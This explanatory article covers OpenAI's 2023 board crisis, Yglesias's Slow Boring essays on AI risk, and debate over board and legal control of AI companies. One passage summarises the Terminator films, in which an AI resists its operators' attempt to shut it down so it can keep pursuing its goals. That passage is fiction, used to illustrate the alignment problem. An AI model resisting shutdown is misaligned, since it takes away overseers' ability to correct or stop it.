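# Slow Boring on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

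## How OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and took him back

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered Altman a job. By the following Wednesday, he had his old job back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. People have since cited the episode in arguments about whether a nonprofit board can restrain a commercial AI company. It is also the background to what the journalist Matthew Yglesias has written about AI companies in Slow Boring, the newsletter he has published on Substack since November 2020.

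### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outdoes people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Training large models takes a lot of expensive computing power, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company as its business arm to raise the money. Investors could earn a return, but only up to a limit.

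The charity stayed on top. When it announced the new company, OpenAI wrote that the company's "primary fiduciary obligation", the legal duty that outranks its others, was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors and employees signed agreements acknowledging the order of priority. A later version of the operating agreement, which the campaign Not For Private Gain has quoted, is blunter: the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." A director who thought a profitable course endangered the mission therefore had a duty to oppose it. (The business kept the capped-profit form until October 2025, when, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains, it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as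 profit.)

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, company president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders who held no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Removing Altman took four votes, so the outsiders needed one of the insiders to join them, and Sutskever did. He later said under oath that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that this happened after several directors left.

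### The five days

The board announced its decision on Friday 17 November. In the statement that OpenAI (2023) published, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this hindered the board's work, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship, though the directors expected him to stay at the company. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported that he quit the same afternoon. By evening, SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) was relaying news of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

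Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know the firing was coming. Testifying in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said a director should have called the company's "largest investor and strategic partner" first. When he reached board members, he could not get a clear account of their reasons. He told the jury it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

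Over the weekend the directors found that almost nobody supported them. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Much of what is public about the board's side of those days comes from Sutskever's pretrial testimony of 1 October 2025, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would go against the mission. He recalled Toner answering that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think the company was in them. Toner recalled a lawyer for OpenAI telling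 her that the firing might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once, Fortune (2023) reported.

Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday the board discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side proposed the merger first. He said that Toner seemed the most supportive and that none of the others objected, but that he was "very unhappy about it". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended.

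On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati as interim chief with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati had been using her two days in the job to try to get Altman and Brockman reinstated. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* dates Shear's term from 19 to 21 November. On the night of the 19th, Pacific time, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group. He testified that he wanted to keep them from starting their own company or going to Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. According to his account in The American Bazaar, Microsoft was also ready to take in much of the staff.

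In a letter that came out on Monday 20 November, OpenAI staff threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board stepped down and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to Bloomberg reporting repeated in 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news summary.

Sutskever was one of the signatories. Three days after voting to fire Altman, he wrote that he "deeply regrets" his part in it, and he too threatened to quit unless the board resigned, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. He explained at the 2026 trial that he had wanted to save the company from destruction, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. He had misjudged how the staff would react. In his deposition,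 he said he had not thought they would cheer, but he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

The directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman late on Tuesday 21 November, and much of the world learned of it on the 22nd. The deal created a new board of three, with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, alongside Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman did not get his board seat back at this point. When he formally returned on 29 November, OpenAI set out the terms and said Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman thanked Shear, whom the board had brought in to replace him, for a "key and constructive role" in the settlement, and told staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

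The board therefore kept its legal power to the end. Altman agreed at the trial that the outgoing directors had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed their own successors. He had earlier said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", a remark that California Insider reported from the courtroom.

### Why the board acted

During that week the public had little more to go on than the phrase "not consistently candid", and people soon began to share a more exciting theory, that OpenAI's researchers had found something dangerous and the board had moved to stop it. On 25 November, Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* that Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and by then ran a competing AI company, had warned that "something scared" Sutskever. Reuters suggested the discovery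 might be Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), an unreleased research project. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* repeated the theory but noted that not even the board would say exactly why it had acted.

The later evidence does not support this story. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had already told staff in a memo that the firing resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Toner said in December 2023 that the cause was a lack of trust and had nothing to do with AI safety. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 she again rejected the idea that a technical advance had frightened the directors.

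The only formal inquiry took place between those two interviews. In December 2023 a committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors fired Altman because trust between him and them had broken down. Worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe, how fast it was developing them or the state of its finances were not the cause. The lawyers also concluded that the old board's public statement had described its reasons accurately and that it had the power to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Based on these findings, the new board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

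That last step calls for some caution, because WilmerHale's client was the board that came in under the deal to bring Altman back, and, as OODAloop (2024) noted, OpenAI published only a summary of the report. But WilmerHale and Toner agree on why the old directors acted, even though they had good reason to differ. Toner lost her seat over the firing and would have looked much better if she could have attributed it to a dangerous AI system.

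Sutskever's testimony further weakens the theory that a sudden discovery scared him. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In 2023 he took his concerns to Toner and then to the other two outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He compiled a 52-page memo, which opens by charging that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs", and setting them against one another. He sent it by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He thought the appropriate action was to fire Altman.

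Toner and McCauley told the 2026 jury much the same. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives. Toner had given the best-known example in 2024, saying the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter.

Safety played some part in the firing, since some of the alleged untruths were about safety checks. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, the directors' distrust came partly from what Altman told them in winter 2022 about a joint safety board. Murati testified that Altman once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he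 had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Sutskever's memo has a section on what appears to be the same episode, which concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody has shown that the model was dangerous, and Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether it had gone through the review. The false assurance troubled the directors because they were part-time overseers responsible for protecting OpenAI's mission of safe AI, and most of what they knew about the company's safety came from Altman. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him, at a time when she thought the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher, as The Mendocino Voice reported.

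The evidence the board acted on was rather thin in places. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever repeated, without checking, her claims that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, and that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. He did not speak to any of the other witnesses OpenAI's lawyer named to him because, he said, it did not occur to him. Asked about it two years later, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale had similarly found that the directors moved on a shortened timetable, gave key parties no notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond. The directors did not foresee that the firing would destabilize the company.

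Sutskever was not neutral toward either side. Weeks before the firing, he had at one point supported removing Toner from the board over an article he remembered as praising Anthropic. When he testified, he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Those ties might have made him more willing to criticize the board's procedure, but they gave him no motive to affirm that he had believed Altman was lying, which he did. At the trial he added that the way Altman behaved would not help anyone achieve a "grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among such goals, 97.9 WEVE reported.

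Murati's position is odder, because she supplied the material for the case against Altman and then led the effort to bring him back. According to 凤凰网, she said in 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she still testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. These statements are compatible, since a person can think a chief executive is untruthful and also think that firing him overnight will wreck the company. Toner said in a deposition that Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realizing that she was the one who decided it.

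Altman disputes the charge. He told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a charity, and the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with the board in 2023.

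## What Slow Boring published before and during the crisis

Matthew Yglesias's Slow Boring is mostly about American politics and policy, with a lot on housing, the economy and how Democrats might win in conservative states. On 14 November 2023, three days before the board fired Altman, Yglesias (2023) reported in *Slow Boring's fourth year* that revenue had grown by a little over 15% in a year. He hoped to help rebuild the moderate wing of the Democratic Party and to think harder about competition with China. He did not mention AI in the post, though he had written about it before.

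### AI risk, longtermism and techno-optimism

In *The case for Terminator analogies*, Yglesias (2022) argued that people who work on AI safety should embrace comparisons to the *Terminator* films, which they often dislike. In the films, a military AI system called Skynet launches a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. Yglesias was interested in Skynet rather than the android with the shotgun that most viewers remember. He considered Skynet a decent introduction to the alignment problem, which he described as how to design a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than people, without accidentally causing a catastrophe.

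The first two films give slightly different reasons for the war, and Yglesias used both. In the first, the system has orders to deal with threats and concludes that all humans are threats. In the second, its operators are frightened by how fast it is learning and try to switch it off, and it fights back because it cannot achieve its goals if it is dead. Yglesias took from the second version the practical lesson that people need to worry about the design of a dangerous system before they build it, because it may be too late by the time they want to disable it.

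The passage closest to the later events at OpenAI is about stopping a single project. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent disaster by destroying the research that leads to Skynet. Yglesias called this naive, and liked the third film for showing that she had only delayed the disaster. He argued that the American, Russian and Chinese militaries are in competition, and that none of them will stop while the others continue. He saw the same flaw in a law against AI research, since it would pass the lead to China. In his view, that leaves the harder job of working out how to build a safe system.

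Yglesias did not extend this to a board that halts its own company while Google and Anthropic carry on, though a reader easily could. He was writing about states and armies, and he mentioned OpenAI only as the maker of the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model GPT-3, which he had write a short piece on the films as a joke. He admitted to having "kinda skimmed" *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk. His case for taking the risk seriously was that computers had improved very quickly in the past and AI seemed to be doing so now. He wasn't sure that it mattered whether the public understood the problem.

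That August he wrote about the people who worried most about it. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and called themselves longtermists because they gave heavy weight to the interests of people in the far future. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, Yglesias argued that the label was confusing, since their main message was that AI research had a significant chance of causing human extinction within 20 to 40 years. Anyone who believes that has reason enough to try to stop it, because people alive today would die too. The argument therefore depends little on moral philosophy, and the controversial part is a factual claim about AI.

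He offered a thought experiment, quoted in the blog post *More Longtermism* (2022), to show where longtermism would make a difference. Suppose climate change has a 0.001% chance of causing human extinction, and killing half of all people would cut that to 0.0001%. He wrote that a certain kind of longtermist would do it, and that most people would find that odd. In a population of eight billion, cutting the risk by nine in a million would save about 72,000 lives on average, while the killing would take four billion. It would save more lives than it took only if extinction would also prevent more than about 440 trillion future lives, and some longtermists do expect numbers that large.

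Yglesias observes that a person can fear AI for quite ordinary reasons. Longtermists can fairly reply that their view concerns the far future whatever they work on, and that many of them fight extinction mainly for the sake of people not yet born. But that reply is about their motives and doesn't contradict his observation. Two of the directors who fired Altman had ties to effective altruism, and if Yglesias is right, one could not tell from those ties alone whether a director held any unusual philosophy.

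Yglesias wrote about the movement again after FTX collapsed in November 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. Yglesias wrote that his own priorities were closer to those of Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, than to those of FTX's charitable fund, and he again called longtermism a bit confused. He had been nervous for the groups counting on Bankman-Fried's money because he understood Bankman-Fried to be indifferent between keeping his fortune and betting all of it on a coin toss. His concern was with donors, and he did not discuss who should govern an AI company.

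About four weeks before the firing, Yglesias published a more direct argument about AI and its limits in Slow Boring's *The techno-optimist's fallacy*. The essay was out by 23 October, when New Savanna's *Tech Utopians and AI Doomers are two sides of the same coin* (2023) quoted its opening. Yglesias was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The fallacy is to start from the true premise that technology has on balance been very good for people and infer that each new technology is good. His counterexamples were crack, cigarettes and the recent improvements in making fentanyl.

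He spent longest on nuclear power. He agreed with the techno-optimists that activists in the 1970s had exaggerated its dangers and helped bring about so much regulation that the industry could not be profitable. But he argued that this didn't mean the best amount of regulation was zero, since nobody wants reactor operators to dump their waste in the sewers.

He thought the manifesto was meant to turn a general fondness for progress into support for rushing to build superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine that aliens with advanced technology were arriving tomorrow. People would be excited but also scared, and with reason, because ships that could cross the ocean were not good news for the indigenous peoples of the Americas. He said he was not qualified to judge whether the AI labs could do what they claimed, but they had made enough progress in five years that he would not dismiss it.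 He called what they were describing "self-evidently risky".

One reader objected in the comments that techno-optimists accept that not all technology is good, but do not trust activists and officials to decide which technology is allowed. This is a better position than the one Yglesias attacked, and his essay does not fully answer it. He argued that a powerful technology needs safeguards, but did not say whether the law or a company's own directors should supply them for AI, a question that arose at OpenAI four weeks later.

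### The Friday mailbags, 17 November to the end of December

Yglesias answers readers' questions in Slow Boring's weekly mailbag. Slow Boring's *New Year, new mailbag* (2024), which was free to all, says the column comes out on Fridays and is normally for paying subscribers. Everyone else can read the top, usually an introduction and a question or two.

The board fired Altman on a Friday, the day Slow Boring runs its mailbag. In the free part of that day's column, *Third anniversary mailbag* (2023), Yglesias noted the falling cost of a Thanksgiving dinner, recommended a congressional candidate in Oregon and began to answer a question about arguing politics with relatives. The column answered questions that readers had already sent in, so it could hardly have covered the firing.

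*Thankful mailbag* (Yglesias, 2023), published on 24 November, was the first column after Altman's return. Yglesias wrote that he would keep the introduction short after a busy week with lots of travel. The two questions outside the paywall are about The New York Times and Argentina's new president, Javier Milei. The subtitle also mentions "the trouble with the long-term". Two days after the crisis ended, this could refer to longtermism and OpenAI's directors, but it could equally refer to budgets, climate policy or economic forecasting. The answer is for subscribers only, so the phrase is not evidence of a view on OpenAI.

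Yglesias (2023) opened *Mailbag*, published on 1 December, by remarking that the weeks between Thanksgiving and New Year always felt like "dead space on the news calendar". None of the 15 questions was about OpenAI. He mentioned AI once, in an answer about children and screens, where he predicted that it would improve online games and worried that people would spend less time together in person. Another reader asked which science fiction he would like to see on screen, and he chose Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*. He said he would love to see it, but did not repeat his point from the *Terminator* essay that a hit film of the book, with its built-in laws to stop robots from harming people, could lead the public toward the alignment problem.

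Yglesias came closest to the subject a week later, in his 8 December column, *What mailbag used to be* (Yglesias, 2023). The column advertised answers on conspiracy theories, bad economic vibes and how to persuade policymakers. A reader named John C also asked whether Yglesias shared the concern that AGI could threaten human existence in the near future, and what might reduce the risk. Yglesias replied, "I'm not going to let the machines find out what I think", and added a link. The question was about the technology, not the company, and we can infer little from the joke about his views on either.

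*Last mailbag of 2023*, the year's final column, does not discuss AI, but it mentions two names from the crisis. Yglesias (2023) wrote about Substack's policy on extremist newsletters and the troubles of Harvard's president, Claudine Gay. He mentioned Microsoft as the maker of Word, which nobody blames for what its users write, and Larry Summers, who had joined OpenAI's board a month earlier, as a former Harvard president whom Gay might want as an ally.

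### How much the silence proves

The three December columns contain 36 questions in total, between nine and 15 each. Full texts of all three circulate outside the paywall, so it is clear that one question is about AI risk and none is about OpenAI. The contents of the two November columns are less certain, because if they were about as long as the December ones, most of their text is behind the paywall.

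The subtitles don't solve this, because they name only a few of the topics. The 8 December column includes a question about AGI, but neither its subtitle nor its free opening hints at it, and a reader without a subscription would reasonably have concluded that the column had nothing to do with AI. The paywalled part of the 24 November mailbag could likewise contain an exchange about Altman.

Those five mailbag columns also cover only five of the seven Fridays from the firing to the end of the year, leaving out 15 and 22 December. They don't show whether Yglesias commented elsewhere. He could have done so in Slow Boring's weekday essays, in his Bloomberg columns or on X. Remarks on Bloomberg or X would count as his view but not as part of Slow Boring's output. Guests wrote some of the weekday essays, and their opinions would not be his.

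There is one later hint that AI was not a regular subject for Yglesias. In *What the AI debate is really about*, published in August 2024, he wrote that he had been thinking and talking to people about AI "for the past few months, without writing about it" (Yglesias, 2024). That probably covers the spring and summer of 2024. It does not extend back to the previous November, so it would be a stretch to read it as an admission that he had ignored the crisis.

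### Nonprofit control, safety-minded boards, Microsoft and the staff

In his publicly readable writing from these weeks, he did not say whether a nonprofit should control a company like OpenAI. He also did not discuss OpenAI's legal structure in the earlier essays.

Yglesias also expressed no opinion in these essays on whether directors who care about safety can restrain a commercial AI company, and the essays support conflicting guesses. He had called superintelligence self-evidently risky, which might suggest sympathy for a board that stands up to its chief executive. But he had also written that shutting down one project just hands the lead to a rival, so he might have doubted that the board could achieve much. Even a settled view on AI risk would not show whether he thought the directors were right to fire Altman, because the later inquiry found that they acted over a loss of trust and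 not over product safety.

Yglesias took no position on Microsoft's job offer or the employees' threat to leave. In his 8 December column, he answered a question about lazy police officers by writing that anyone who wants to raise standards in a workplace must first ask whether they can replace the people who quit in protest, the people they fire for breaking the new rules, and the people who stay but turn surly. His point was that reformers had demanded better conduct from the police while cutting both their prestige and their budgets. A reader with OpenAI in mind could easily misread the passage, because the company's directors had just run into the first of those three problems.

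## Whether a nonprofit board can restrain an AI company

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Altman but could not make the decision last a week. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, blamed this on the nonprofit structure in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*. Others blamed the directors, and an article from the business school IMD described the affair as having an air of "desperate amateurishness". Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, concluded that only the law can restrain AI companies. Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the departed directors, reached a similar view the following spring in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, which called on governments to step in.

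### Why the power to fire Altman was not control

OpenAI's directors could not count on keeping the company's staff, equipment or products when they fired its chief executive. Normally, all three stay in place while a board looks for a replacement.

OpenAI's staff could leave together because Microsoft had assured every employee of a position, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts. Without such an offer, a threat by 700 people to resign is usually hard to carry out, because they all need new jobs at once and each has to worry that the others will stay. Skilled AI developers were in such demand, though, that many could have found work elsewhere anyway.

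They would not have had to start from nothing, either. According to Stratechery, Microsoft already had a perpetual license to all of OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI, including the source code and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived, as The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explained. On paper, the directors could therefore keep Microsoft away from some future system, but not from the models it had already licensed.

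Microsoft also supplied the computing power. Much of its $13 billion investment was in credits for its cloud service, Azure, and it had not yet handed over a large part of the total. Altman once told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut off access to its servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed".

Employees also had their own money at stake. Many held equity in OpenAI but had had few chances to sell it. A sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital, which closed in February 2024, valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, a $1 million stake would have grown to about $2.8 million. While Altman was out, investors were backing away from deals to buy employees' shares and considering marking OpenAI's equity down to zero.

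The directors could remove Altman from OpenAI but could not stop him and his colleagues from doing the same work elsewhere. Toner had told the executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Her position is hard to defend if the same researchers would likely end up working on the same models at Microsoft, which had no duty to put the mission ahead of profit. Lostri and colleagues similarly argued that the firing threatened to move Altman from a company with some checks on him to one that would encourage him to release products as fast as possible.

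Nobody has shown how much the money mattered to the people who signed the letter. The Harvard chapter's account of their motives is openly speculative, and the staff had other reasons to be angry, including that the board had told them almost nothing. Microsoft was also constrained, because it had built OpenAI's models into products from Windows to Office and its shares fell on the news of the firing. But only the directors' position got worse with each day.

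### Whether the structure was bound to fail

Thompson wrote his Stratechery article when Altman seemed to be on his way to Microsoft. He accepted that the directors were doing their job, since their duty was to the mission and not to investors, but he complained that they had authority without leverage. OpenAI needed enormous computing power and had barred itself from an ordinary venture capital deal, so it gave Microsoft rights to its technology in return for cloud credits. Thompson concluded that self-interest aligns people and companies better than rules do, and that the crisis had discredited every alternative to the for-profit corporation.

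Thompson was right about the dependence, but for-profit companies can be dependent too. Anthropic, a for-profit public benefit corporation, has relied heavily on Google and Amazon. Thompson was also judging OpenAI largely as a business partner. An ordinary board would have been more predictable for Microsoft because it would have had less reason to fire a successful chief executive. That would have avoided the conflict between profit and safety, but it would not have improved safety. Thompson acknowledged that he had long opposed AI "doomers" and calls for regulation, and that he was wary of a story that fitted his views so well.

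The Harvard chapter gives a more exact explanation, starting from the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company, planning to raise its profits by polluting more. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, does not feel responsible for it, and sells. Boards anticipate this and drop the commitment themselves to keep control. One defense Hart and Zingales considered is a board that shareholders cannot vote out, like that of a charitable foundation.

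According to the chapter, OpenAI had a board of that kind and drifted anyway because the pressure came from "superstakeholders" rather than ordinary shareholders. These are employees and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell or sue, but OpenAI's engineers and Microsoft could stop the company's work.

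If this is correct, the problem is hard to fix, because start-ups are short of cash and so pay people in equity. A company could grant more shares when it meets safety goals, but somebody would have to measure safety, and a danger decades away will do little to restrain a researcher whose shares vest in three years. The company could instead raise cash with bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its social purpose, but few investors would want them.

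McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, pointed to Denmark, where nonprofit foundations own and run many businesses. Studies generally find that these businesses do as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. The thinner research on social benefits suggests that they do at least as well there too. This counts against Thompson's sweeping claim about for-profit corporations. It is less relevant to OpenAI, because performing well over many years is different from halting your main project while competitors continue theirs. McDonnell and Rozenshtein acknowledged that a cautious lab does little for the world's safety if Google or Microsoft rushes ahead, and that for-profit rivals can probably raise more money and lure away its engineers.

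### Whether the directors simply did it badly

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas complained, in IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, that the company was at the mercy of four people who had explained themselves only very vaguely. They wanted corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity. Later evidence supports the complaint about the directors' conduct, since they gave no notice, made no full inquiry and relied on unchecked claims.

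It is harder to say whether a well-run firing would have lasted. The directors had a reason for secrecy beforehand, because Sutskever thought Altman would find a way to stop them, but that reason no longer applied once they had fired him on the Friday afternoon. They had a 52-page memo and complaints from senior executives, yet they gave the staff only a phrase of explanation. If Murati had publicly supported the directors, employees would have heard the case against Altman from somebody they worked with every day. Toner later said that Murati decided the outcome, which suggests that it was not inevitable.

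But a fuller statement would have exposed Murati as the source of most of the evidence, some of which was secondhand. Better preparation would surely have improved the directors' chances, but the other side would have kept its leverage because Microsoft's offer would still have been open and the share sale still in danger.

The directors also gave in partly by choice, since they could legally have refused and let OpenAI fall apart. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, argued that they restored Altman because they saw no absolute safety problem that would justify ending the company, and that this showed their good faith. The crisis therefore tested a board that had lost trust in its chief executive. A board that believed a particular model was about to do terrible harm might have held out longer, and more of the staff might have taken its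 side.

### Whether the law has to do it instead

Lostri and colleagues, writing in Lawfare six days after Altman's return was announced, called the idea of meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms "a chimera". A company that wants both safety and sales has to keep choosing between them, and they thought commercial pressure would win in the long run. They compared AI with cybersecurity, where the US government spent decades promoting voluntary standards while companies kept shipping insecure products because security was not profitable. They argued that if society wants AI companies to slow down, it cannot leave that to the companies, but they did not say what the rules for AI should be, or even that regulation was the right course overall.

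Slow Boring assumed that the board had fired Altman for moving too fast, and gave some weight to the story about Q*. Later evidence is against both. Its argument about leverage still holds, because the staff and Microsoft could have made the same threats whatever the directors' motive was. The idea that commerce defeated safety in November 2023 is weaker, because the employees were defending a chief executive whose removal nobody had properly explained to them, and no safety measure was at stake in the letter they signed.

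Toner and McCauley, who had more direct experience, wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's approach and now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, because it had a charitable mission and a nonprofit in charge. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they stood by the decision to fire Altman and saw bad signs in his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff.

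Former directors have an interest in blaming the structure rather than how they used it. Their argument also depends on OpenAI having been the most favorable case for board control. It had the strongest formal protections, but its board was part-time and inexperienced.

Taylor and Summers replied for the new board, also in The Economist. They rejected the former directors' account of events, cited WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not caused the firing, and said they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience with Altman doesn't answer Toner's complaint, which was about how he had treated the previous board, and a chief executive who has just survived a firing has good reason to be open with the directors who took over. The two sides disagreed less about regulation than their tone suggested. According to The Star, the new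 board agreed that AI requires effective regulation and said OpenAI had held talks with government officials.

Rozenshtein was more doubtful about regulation in his later article with McDonnell than in the one he wrote in 2023. He and McDonnell pointed out that regulators know less than the companies do and may come under the companies' influence, that research can move abroad, and that governments that want AI for military use may not want to restrain it. They suggested combining law with corporate governance. A regulator could test well-governed companies less often, or appoint one or more directors to their boards. At the extreme, the law could allow only companies with an approved governance structure to develop AI. Their biggest worry was that an impressive governance structure might lull regulators into doing too little.

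The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis also looked for a middle course, in Fortune in May 2026. He wrote of the 2023 crisis, "The capital won." He did not expect Congress to write rules fast enough, and proposed that courts judge how AI companies make safety decisions. Companies would have to document expert advice, make named officers responsible and report audits to an independent board committee. Courts already review boards' decisions to sell a company in a similar way. But a company could follow a careful process and still make a dangerous choice.

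### What became of the board's power

By late 2024, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control by turning its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold only a "significant" stake. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expected the new status to be "a fig leaf", since outsiders have few ways to hold such a company to its public purpose. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control.

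The restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025 was a compromise. The business became a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in charge. The foundation received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, so the foundation's control rests on its right to appoint and remove the company's directors rather than on its shareholding. Summers left the board a few weeks later, after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Metz (2025) reported in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*.

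The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI as part of the change. The central one, according to Fortune (2025), is that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. These officials matter because usually only a charity's directors and the state attorney general can sue to hold it to its purpose.

Musk tried to do so anyway, as a founder and donor. In Musk v. Altman he asked for Altman's removal from the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status and hundreds of billions of dollars in damages. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously in less than two hours that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. The Decoder noted that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions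 about timing and did not reach Musk's allegations against Altman and Brockman. The ruling left the new structure in place but was not an endorsement of it. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

The directors have their most specific power over safety through the Safety and Security Committee. Peters reported in The Verge in September 2024 that OpenAI was making it an independent board committee with authority to delay model launches. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs it, and D'Angelo was among its members. Kolter sits on the foundation's board and not the company's, but he may attend all of the company's board meetings and see its information on safety decisions. According to UNB, he said the agreements with the attorneys general confirmed the committee's authority to delay or block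 releases.

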